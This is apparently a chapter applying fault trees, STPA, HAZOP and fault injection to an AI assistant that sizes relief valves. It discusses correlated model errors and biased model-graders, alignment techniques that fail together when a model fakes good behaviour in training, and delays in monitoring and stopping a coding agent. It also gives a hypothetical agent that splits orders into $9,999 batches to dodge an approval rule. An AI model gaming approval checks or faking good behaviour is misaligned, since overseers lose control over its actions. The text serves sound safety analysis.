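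A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* treats these sets as the qualitative result of the method and the probabilities as the quantitative one. If a minimal cut set contains only one event, that fault alone can cause the harm.

### A wrong valve size, with independent safeguards

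Take "a wrong valve size is signed" as the top event. The figures below are invented, and each applies to one task.

- A wrong valve size is signed (AND)
  - The draft is wrong (OR)
    - D: the index returned a superseded document, 0.002
    - T: the calculation tool returned a wrong value, 0.001
    - M: the model misread something, 0.007
  - C: the checker misses the error, 0.1
  - E: the engineer misses the error, 0.2

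With + for OR and × for AND, the tree becomes

(D + T + M) × C × E = D×C×E + T×C×E + M×C×E,

which gives three minimal cut sets of three events each. The draft is wrong in about 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.007 = 0.010 of tasks. If each safeguard misses every kind of error equally often, whatever the other safeguard does, the probability of the top event is

0.010 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002.

At 20 requests a day, the engineer would sign a wrong valve size about once every 250 days.

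### When the safeguards share a cause

Now suppose that the checker looks up the latent heat in the same index as the model. When the index returns the old sheet, the checker compares the old value with itself and passes the draft every time. D now belongs in two places in the tree, because it spoils the draft and defeats the check:

(D + T + M) × (D + C) × E = D×E + T×C×E + M×C×E.

D and E are now enough to cause the top event without C, so the cut set D×C×E shrinks to D×E. The analyst can see this before estimating any probabilities.

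The probability rises to 0.002 × 0.2 + 0.008 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00056. The engineer may also be more likely to miss this error, because the draft cites a genuine data sheet and the checker has approved it. If the engineer misses it 60 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.00136, nearly seven times the original figure.

| | Independent safeguards | Checker reads the same index | Engineer also misses old sheets more often |
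|---|---|---|---|
| From a superseded document | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| From a wrong tool value | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| From a misreading | 0.00014 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| Total per task | 0.0002 | 0.00056 | 0.00136 |
| Chance of harm, given a superseded document | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The engineer now signs a wrong size about every 37 days, although the model, the tool and the index are as reliable as before. When the index returns an old document, the chance that a wrong size gets through is 0.6 instead of 0.02.

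Including the shared causes also changes the priorities. A team that believed the independent figures would work on misreadings, which make up 70 per cent of the total, and would expect halving them to cut the risk by 35 per cent. The actual cut would be about 5 per cent. Giving the checker its own source for the latent heat, so that it again catches nine old sheets in ten, reduces the total to 0.00028 without any improvement to the model.

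The engineer's 60 per cent is awkward to draw in a fault tree because an old sheet makes a miss more likely without making it certain. The usual workaround is to split E into two basic events, one for old sheets and one for everything else. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), which deals with perception in automated driving, argues that restricting the diagram of causes to a tree drastically limits what engineers can model. In a Bayesian network, each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes, so the engineer's table would include both 0.6 and 0.2. Splitting the event is easier when there is only one such dependency, but a network is probably worth the extra work when there are dozens.

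### Where a figure like 0.007 comes from

Engineers can look up how often a type of pressure sensor fails, but not how often a language model misreads a data sheet, because that depends on the data sheet. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives three reasons why these models are hard to rate. Their skills are uneven in ways that people don't expect, so a model might summarise the market trends in a financial report flawlessly but be unable to read its graphs reliably. Their behaviour can be brittle, changing with small changes in the input. Their output is also partly random.

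As with occurrence scores in FMEA, a rate therefore holds only for a stated mix of work. Engineers call that mix an operational profile: a list of the kinds of task the system will meet and how often each occurs. The figure of 0.007 might come from a profile like this one, which is also invented:

| Source document | Share of tasks | Model misreads it | Engineer misses an error in it |
|---|---|---|---|
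| Clean digital sheet | 90% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Scanned sheet | 8% | 4% | 60% |
| Handwritten record | 2% | 10% | 85% |
| Average over all tasks | | 0.7% | 20% |

The 0.007 is therefore a conditional probability, which would change with the mix of documents even if the model stayed the same.

The last column matters for the AND gate. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.007 × 0.2 = 0.0014 as the chance that the model misreads a document and the engineer would miss it. Working through the rows separately gives

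0.9 × 0.002 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.0039,

almost three times as much. The model and the engineer share no component and never influence each other in this example. They simply both do badly on bad documents. An analyst can reduce this problem by splitting the tree by type of document, provided that somebody has noticed which types matter.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, puts a learned component into a fault tree for an aircraft emergency braking system. A neural network watches a camera while the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew about No Entry signs. Recommended practice leaves errors in conventional software out of such trees, because aviation controls them through the rigour of development instead of a failure rate. Pai follows that practice for the ordinary code but enters the network as a basic event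 with a probability:

P(failure) = Σ<sub>x</sub> 1<sub>f</sub>(x) × P(x).

Here P(x) is the probability that the system receives input x, and 1<sub>f</sub>(x) is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. A network that has stopped learning gets a particular image wrong either every time or never, so the only randomness is in which images it receives. For a language model, which can give different answers to the same request, 1<sub>f</sub>(x) is replaced by the probability of a wrong answer to x.

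The target for the network's part of the tree is at most 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation. The system looks at twelve images and confirms a sign if at least six of them show it. If the images are independent and the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of them, the chance of seven or more misses is

Σ<sub>i=7</sub><sup>12</sup> C(12, i) × 0.1<sup>i</sup> × 0.9<sup>12−i</sup> ≈ 0.00005,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images from twelve. That is comfortably within the target, and any miss rate up to about 12.4 per cent would be. But fog that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. If all twelve images always succeeded or failed together, the system would miss 10 per cent of signs, 2,000 times the calculated rate. Pai defends the independence assumption for this example. Anyone borrowing the method would have to defend it again.

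### How much testing a low rate demands

The 30,000 requests in the FMEA example came from the rule n ≈ 3/p, where p is the true failure rate and n is the number of consecutive tasks needed without a failure. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent at about n = 3/p. To support the 0.0002 in the valve tree with the same confidence, testers need 15,000 consecutive tasks without a failure, or about 23,700 tasks in total if one fails.

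Testing the parts separately is cheaper. To check the assumption that the checker misses 10 per cent of errors, testers can plant a few hundred errors and count. Werling and colleagues caution that data are usually scarce for reliable components, so engineers should state the uncertainty in each estimate as well as the estimate. Even moderate precision can be expensive. Pai wants the network's measured error rate to lie within ε = 0.012 of the true one, with at most a δ = 0.001 chance of being further off, and uses a standard bound:

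n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 26,393 independent samples.

All that effort goes into an error rate of around 10 per cent.

Counting failures is impractical for the most critical systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour as an example of the rate that extreme risks require. By the rule above, testers would need three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers of aircraft controls reach such rates through disciplined design and a detailed understanding of how the system works. They seldom have that understanding of a learned component, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) give very low confidence by comparison. They warn that putting more effort into everyday methods does not make those methods adequate for critical systems.

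Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish how safe a system is judged to be from how sure anyone can be of that judgement. In the valve example, suppose the team is 95 per cent sure that the risk is 0.0002 per task, but thinks it could be 0.01 if the analysis has missed something important. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00069, and most of it comes from the possibility that the analysis missed something. Refining the 0.0002 further would be a waste of time until the team has addressed that 5 per cent doubt.

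### The beta factor

When engineers know that two parts share causes of failure but can't list them all, they often use the beta-factor model. It divides each part's failures into a share β that affects both parts at once and a remainder that strikes each part independently. If each part fails with probability p,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose the plant has a second language model read each data sheet, and each model misreads 0.7 per cent of them. If the models err independently, both misread the same sheet with probability 0.007² = 0.000049. With β at 10 per cent, that probability is 0.00074, fifteen times as high. At low error rates the βp term is much larger than the other, so halving both models' error rates only halves the joint failures. If the errors were independent, it would cut them to a quarter.

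For duplicated hardware, engineers commonly use values of β of 10 per cent or less. For pairs of language models, a rough value follows from the correlation between their errors, which several groups have measured. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. For two models with the same error rate p and correlation ρ, it reduces to

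P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

When p is small, this is close to ρp, so the correlation serves as β. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true-or-false claims and found a correlation of 0.25 between their written answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports averages of 0.46 and 0.38 on two sets of test questions, using 15 models from nine providers. Using β = 0.1 from hardware practice would therefore underestimate the probability of joint failure by a factor of two to five.

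These correlations come from tests with fairly high error rates, and nobody knows whether they hold at 0.7 per cent. They were also measured on sound questions. If both models receive the old data sheet, both will report the old latent heat, whatever their correlation on a benchmark.

### Whether a different model helps

Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the benefit of choosing the second model from another developer's family is largely illusory. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

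That conclusion may be too pessimistic for the relief-valve assistant. In their tests, the models erred often enough for the p² term to account for about half of the shared errors, and lowering the correlation does not reduce that half. At an error rate of 0.007, the p² term is almost zero. If the new model was as accurate as the old one, the same drop in correlation would cut the probability of a joint misreading by roughly a quarter, from about 0.0026 to 0.0019. This reduction is useful, but the second model would still miss 27 per cent of the first one's misreadings.

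Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli's panel of nine came from seven families, and its number of effectively independent votes was

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With an error correlation of 0.391, a panel of similar models is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent models, however many join it. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points. Kohli counted the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings, which would make the true correlation lower.

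Chen's main result is that models all fail on the same question more often than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. In a larger pool of 67 models, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Chen's statistical models, which used those correlations, predicted only about 2 per cent.

The failure rates of single models and pairs don't determine how often three models fail together. For example, the failures of three models could depend on two fair coin tosses. Model 1 fails when the first coin lands heads, model 2 fails when the second does, and model 3 fails when the coins match. Each model then fails half the time, each pair fails together a quarter of the time, and all three fail together a quarter of the time. If model 3 instead fails when the coins differ, the rates for single models and pairs stay the same, but the three models never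 fail together. For a tree with three or more similar safeguards, the analyst therefore needs a separate basic event for all of them failing at once, with its own evidence.

The 17 problems are a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure shared by every model. But Chen saw the same pattern elsewhere. All the models in a pool failed on the same 7.9 per cent of programming tasks, and on the same 12.7 per cent of graduate science questions whose answers, like a relief-valve draft, had to be written out instead of chosen from a list.

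When two models are both wrong, the most dangerous case is when their answers match, because two different valve sizes would at least prompt someone to check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers match across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. On another the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two, so a plant could buy both in the honest belief that they were independent checks.

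The trend is also unhelpful, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even across developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with 130 models and a measure that discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They considered whether the better models were failing on the same hard questions, but similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old, but Chen's more recent pool gives no sign that the problem has gone away.

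Goel and colleagues also had models mark one another's answers without a key, and the markers favoured models that made mistakes like their own. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. If the plant uses a model to estimate C, the checker's miss rate, that estimate could have the same bias.

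Gorbett and colleagues describe a method that finds some shared errors when nobody has the right answers. Testers give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "the valve must pass more than 3.5 kilograms per second" and "the valve must pass less than 3.5". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses those the models make consistently, as when two models that had read the old sheet both answer "less" every time.

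### Whether alignment techniques fail together

The same arithmetic applies when AI developers rely on "defence in depth", which means several layers of protection, each meant to prevent harm by itself. With ten layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time, harm gets through with a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the layers fail independently and 1 in 10 if they always fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) use this example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to ask where between these extremes to place alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend.

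They took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged every pairing. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with an AI model giving the feedback, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's table, five conditions threaten all three:

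- The system's capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The system learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on some narrow bad task makes it misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

If an analyst put the three techniques under an AND gate, each of these conditions would be close to a single-event cut set. A cut set makes failure certain, but Dung and Mai count a condition as a threat if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure.

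Other combinations overlap less. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Only the last condition on the list threatens both techniques. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose system. The two techniques with the fewest clear weaknesses in the table would also require developers to give up the most performance or do the most work.

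The table records the judgement of two philosophers and computer scientists, which they call exploratory, and contains no measurements. At least one row is doubtful, because the table marks iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems, as free of deception and collusion, while the text lists both as risks. The case that the three cheap techniques share weaknesses is stronger, because all three adjust the same kind of pretrained model in much the same way.

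### The objection that AI does not fail at random

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that neither FMEA nor fault trees suit AI. Engineers know what an electrical component should do, and they can measure how often such components fail because the causes are random. Software has no such failure rate because its failures come from flaws in the design. For example, if two parts of a program sometimes write to the same variable at the wrong moment, the flaw will remain until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf holds that treating these systematic failures as random is technically infeasible and does not help anyone find the flaws behind them.

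On this view, learned components add to the problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf adds that methods centred on failed parts miss harm that emerges from the whole system. The paper recommends assessing hazards at the system level, within an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

The old data sheet illustrates Khlaaf's point. The index returns the wrong document for every request about that vessel and the right one for every other vessel, so no individual request has a 0.002 chance of going wrong. An engineer who treated 0.002 as a property of the index, like the failure rate of a spring, would badly underestimate the chance of failure on the next request about that vessel.

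But a fault tree is useful even without rates. The two-event cut set in the valve example came from logic alone, and it exposed a systematic design flaw, a checker that relies on the index it is supposed to check. Similarly, an earlier published analysis of the braking system had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but Pai's redrawn tree showed that the alert can also be missing while every system is running. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in software products, says that rough categories such as "likely" and "very unlikely" are usually enough to rank a tree's findings.

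Probabilities also remain meaningful despite the objection if analysts treat them as conditional. A component that fails systematically can still have a meaningful failure frequency, because its requests vary even if it always responds to a given request in the same way. In Pai's formula, all the randomness is in P(x). This argument requires a trustworthy description of the inputs, which Pai regards as a key part of defining the operational design domain. Khlaaf's remedy therefore supplies the description that the probabilities require, so the two positions are closer than they look.

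The reply holds for an assistant that only sizes relief valves, at a plant where the mix of vessels and documents is known. It does not hold for a general-purpose assistant whose uses nobody has listed, because there is no profile to average over, or against an attacker, who chooses the requests. It stops holding when the provider changes the model, and it can't support the very low rates that Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind. It also covers only the causes in the tree.

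Khlaaf's point about emergent harm also holds. Suppose the plant requires a yearly review of its data sheets, and the solvent changed last month. The index still counts as up to date. The checker correctly tests arithmetic, units and ranges, as its specification requires. The engineer's instructions are to review the choice of scenario and rely on the checker for the numbers. An analyst who builds the tree by asking how each part might break will find nothing broken, even though the valve is a quarter too small.

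## Analysing control and interaction between parts

To catch hazards that involve no broken part, engineers can examine the decisions that people and programs make, and the information behind each one.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors on the legs signalled touchdown but also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software's requirements did not mention this, so the software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

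Leveson and Thomas call anything that directs something else a controller, whether a program, a pilot or a safety team. A controller's process model is its picture of what it directs. If that model is wrong, the controller can follow its rules perfectly and still cause an accident. Avižienis and colleagues would call the lander's missing requirement a fault, but no part departed from its specification, so a list of ways that parts can break might easily omit it.

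### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A wrong process model can also start with a single broken part. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. During manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS acted whenever the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

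The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described two crashes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed again. Boeing had designed it to repeat the command for as long as the high reading persisted. Later in the flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right, killing all 157 people on board.

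Before certification, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on assumptions about pilots that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued.

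Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the simulated tail directly, without simulating the false sensor reading. On the real flights, that reading also set off warnings that the simulator pilots had not faced: the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect a crew's response.

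FAA (2022), the regulator's summary of its review of the aircraft, lists reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. An analyst could have found both with an FMEA by tracing a high reading through MCAS, but would have had more trouble seeing from a worksheet that the same fault caused the dangerous command and made it harder for the crew to respond. The fault tree for the relief valve had the same structure once the checker shared the model's index.

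The crew provided some protection. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, different pilots met the same fault, eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Boeing's mistake was to rely on a prompt and correct response without testing how pilots responded to this fault.

### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of finding such problems in advance. The analyst begins by identifying losses, which are outcomes that a stakeholder considers unacceptable. For the relief-valve assistant, the main loss is injury to people.

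A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Here the hazard is a vessel in service whose valve passes less than the required flow. The fire is not part of the hazard because the plant can control the size of its valves but can't fully control when a fire starts. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that every vessel in service must have a valve that passes at least the required flow.

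The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. The engineer sends requests to the assistant, which submits drafts for the engineer to sign or reject. The assistant also queries the index, which returns documents, and calls the calculation tool, which returns results.

For each control action, the analyst asks how a hazard could arise if the action is not taken, if it is taken, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. The table shows this analysis for "submit draft for signature", assuming that the document index is faulty.

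| Kind | Unsafe control action | How the faulty index could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant submits no draft when the present valve is too small for the new solvent | The old sheet gives a flow of 3 kilograms per second, which the present valve can pass, so the model reports that no change is needed |
| Provided | The assistant submits a draft when its latent heat belongs to a solvent that the vessel no longer contains | The index returns the old sheet |
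| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant submits a draft after operators have filled the vessel with the new solvent | The index returns nothing until the next day |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The assistant leaves a draft open for signature after the plant has corrected its data sheet | The index does not report corrections to documents it has already supplied |

Under the earlier pass criterion, a missing draft was acceptable after a fault. The first row shows that this holds only if the vessel stays out of service until somebody signs a correct draft. Otherwise the plant keeps running with an undersized valve, and the checker and the engineer have nothing to review.

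A complete entry has five parts: the controller, the kind of action, the action itself, the context and the hazard. The context must describe the real situation. "When the model believes the sheet is current" is not a valid context, because a belief is a possible cause of the unsafe action, and the analyst looks for causes in the next step.

Some analysts might class an assistant's draft as feedback rather than a control action, because the engineer supervises the assistant. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two usually has little effect on the results, because the analyst later examines missing and delayed feedback and finds the same problems.

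The second row stays on the list even though the checker or the engineer might catch the error. STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts list unsafe actions even when safeguards exist. Boeing did roughly the opposite when it gave MCAS a milder rating because it assumed pilots would respond well.

### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might happen, or why a safe one might not have its intended effect. Leveson and Thomas suggest looking for a physical failure of the controller, bad decision rules, an unsafe instruction from another controller or a wrong process model. An analyst can read a program's decision rules but not a language model's. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, says its usual steps need reinterpreting for such controllers.

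For a draft based on the wrong solvent, the process model is the best place to start. It could be wrong for several reasons:

- The index returns the old sheet because nobody removed it.
- The index returns both sheets, and the model uses the wrong one.
- The plant has filed the new sheet, but the index updates only once a week.
- Nothing in the system tells the assistant what the vessel contains now.

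The last two scenarios can occur even when no part is broken. Repairing the index or using a better model would not supply the missing information about the vessel's contents. The plant would need a new connection, for example one that compares the solvent in each draft with the operators' current records and blocks submission if they differ.

A safe action can also go wrong on its way to the engineer. The assistant might submit a corrected draft while the signing software still displays the old one. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in the list.

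### Guide words for each connection

The plant's engineers may already know HAZOP (hazard and operability study) from their work on pipes and vessels. In a HAZOP, a team describes what should flow through each part of a design, then uses a list of guide words to imagine how the flow could deviate. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

In the connection between the language model and the calculation tool, the model should send the right numbers for every credible overpressure event and choose the right equation for each. The tool should return the results before the model writes the draft. For the solvent fire, the correct inputs are 1,200 kilowatts and 300 kilojoules per kilogram, and the correct result is 4 kilograms per second.

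| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The model sends nothing to the tool | It finds a finished calculation in an earlier draft | The new draft repeats an old flow |
| More | The heat input is 2,400 kilowatts | The model counts the same fire twice | The tool returns 8 kilograms per second, and the valve is too large |
| Part of | The model sends the fire but not the blocked outlet | The engineer's request mentions only a fire | The valve passes 4 kilograms per second instead of 5 |
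| Other than | The model chooses the equation for a vessel full of gas | Two functions in the tool have similar names | The draft contains a plausible flow from the wrong equation |
| Late | The result of a corrected calculation arrives after the model has written the draft | The tool is busy | The draft keeps the first, wrong result |

The team has to apply each word to each quantity separately, because "more" heat input makes the valve too large, while "more" latent heat makes it too small. Applying "more" to the latent heat also leads the team back to the old data sheet.

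HAZOP, like a malfunction analysis under ISO 26262, depends on a good description of what should happen. It suits the connection between the assistant and the tool because engineers can specify every input and output. Its guide words would be harder to apply to a free-form conversation between two agents.

### Applications to advanced AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to an AI company's safeguards and found human, organisational and feedback problems that unstructured analysis might miss, such as security staff who lacked the authority to enforce a shutdown. The method need not take much staff time. The paper cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

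*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent used inside an AI company. The company is a generic one, modelled on public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Its control structure has three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent, which can change the company's code.

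In one unsafe control action, the safety staff stop the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. In one scenario, the staff correctly see the need to stop it, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, the warning waits in a queue. Such delays have some basis in practice, since OpenAI reported that its monitoring took 30 minutes to review the activity of internal coding agents. The harm could therefore occur even if the monitor, the staff and the stop command all worked as specified.

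Carlucci and colleagues argue that methods based on failed components miss such problems, but they rejected FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP without trying them on the same system. An FMEA team that used "late" as a failure mode could well have listed a late stop command. But the team might have attributed the delay to a crashed monitor and never questioned an approval procedure that was working as written.

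They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's and machines' work can combine to cause harm. Human reviewers receive the agent's explanation with its code. Carlucci and colleagues predict that reviewers will check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently, even when they have plenty of time. Similarly, an engineer who reads a tidy account of a solvent fire before opening the data sheet may only check whether the data fit the account.

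The staff who set the company's policies affect the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors at once. If they gradually relax the rules to save time, several safeguards weaken together. A fault tree that treated these safeguards as independent would become less accurate over time, even though no component had failed.

These findings describe possible events, not observed ones. Carlucci and colleagues worked from companies' accounts of how they operate, and used a language model to propose loss scenarios and help identify the FRAM patterns. They say that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

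Engineers can turn some findings into fixed rules. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant with three tools, for listing events, changing events and sending emails. A user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and sends a colleague an email that reveals the medical appointment as the reason. Each tool works as intended, and the leak comes from using them together.

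Doshi and colleagues used their adaptation of STPA to derive a rule that private event details must not go into an email to someone who is not attending the event. Software outside the language model would enforce it. In a formal model of the assistant, an automatic search found leaks without the rules and none with them, up to a fixed number of steps. They had not yet built the enforcement software, so the result shows that the rules allow useful work, but not that they would hold in a real product. The plant could write a similar rule that blocks any draft whose flow has no matching entry in the calculation tool's log.

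### When several agents work together

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for finding the causes of loss of control, but leaves systems with several AI agents for later work. Researchers at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, address such systems in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents" and describe six ways in which a group of agents can fail. The plant examples below are invented.

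| Failure mode | What happens | Relief-valve example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on one agent's mistake | One agent reads 1,200 kilowatts as 120, and the others choose a tiny valve |
| Communication failure | Agents lose or misunderstand information | "Checked" means the arithmetic to one agent and the data sheet to another |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents based on similar models share a weakness | Three agents misread the same scanned sheet |
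| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | Two agents abandon the correct flow after a third confidently gives another |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what another knows or will do | One agent has the record of the solvent change but does not pass it on |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue goals that conflict | One agent seeks cheaper valves and another seeks faster approvals, so they drop the costliest event |

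Communication failures can occur even when every message is accurate. In one of the Institute's hypothetical cases, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A public-relations agent takes this to mean the substation is fixed, and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. An FMEA of each agent alone would probably miss this failure, because the grid agent's report is accurate and the public-relations agent's announcement is reasonable given how it understood the report.

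Agents with mixed motives can work against the organisation's safeguards. In another hypothetical case, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to limit the money tied up in them. The second agent requires approval for orders over $10,000, so the first splits its orders into batches of $9,999. Each agent meets its target, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can both produce a unanimous wrong answer, but they need different remedies. In monoculture collapse, the agents share a weakness and will agree even without communicating, so the plant needs a check based on a different source. If the agents are instead copying each other, as in conformity bias, it may be enough to collect each agent's answer before it sees the others'.

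The Institute's researchers assume that one organisation controls all the agents, and they mostly leave out deliberate deception. They suggest ways to estimate how likely each failure is but leave the organisation to judge how severe it would be. Their cases illustrate how failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often they happen. Experiments with faulty messages are better evidence for that.

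### Why these methods give no probabilities

Neither STPA nor HAZOP produces a probability of harm. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities require random failures, and that software and people do not fail at random. Khlaaf made a similar objection to fault trees for AI. The reply to both is that a system can fail with a measurable frequency if its requests vary in a known way. But an analyst has to get that frequency from tests or operating records, because the control structure does not contain it.

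Carlucci and colleagues found no suitable data on the loss of control over advanced AI, because no catastrophic case has occurred and tests of whether models tend to behave dangerously are immature. They declined to rank their findings because numbers based on public documents would look more reliable than they were. Mylius likewise defends expert judgement where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. An analyst can still rank STPA results by how serious the resulting losses would be, but not by likelihood.

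The methods do not guarantee a complete list either. Leveson and Thomas say the four categories of unsafe control action are provably complete, but the analyst's entries under each category may still be incomplete. For example, an analyst who left the operators' records out of the diagram might never notice that the assistant needs them.

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in less time. Leveson developed STPA, and some of the comparisons come from STPA workshops, so independent trials would be more convincing. The interviews by Rismani and colleagues recorded only first impressions of STPA and FMEA, so they do not settle whether STPA performs better.

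A plant that changes its solvents every month could have the same STPA table as one that changes them once a decade. To decide whether a connection to the operators' records is worth its cost, each plant would have to count its solvent changes, measure how long old sheets stay in the index, and use those figures in a fault tree.

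## Testing assistants with faulty tools and messages

A plant can use its records to count how often its data sheets go out of date, but not how often the assistant, the checker or the engineer would notice. Engineers can estimate that by fault injection, which means introducing a fault on purpose to see how the system behaves. For example, they can put an old sheet into a test copy of the index. The results give an estimate of P(H | x, f), the chance of harm given a situation x and a fault f. They can't be used to estimate P(f), the chance of the fault, because the testers decide how often it occurs.

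### How a fault-injection experiment works

For the relief-valve assistant, an experiment might go like this:

1. Choose the place, such as the connection between the calculation tool and the language model.
2. Choose the fault. Here the injector, a small program on that connection, multiplies every flow by 0.75, so that a correct 4 kilograms per second becomes 3.
3. Choose how long the fault lasts and which calls it affects. If chance decides, record the random seed, a number that lets a computer repeat the same random choices.
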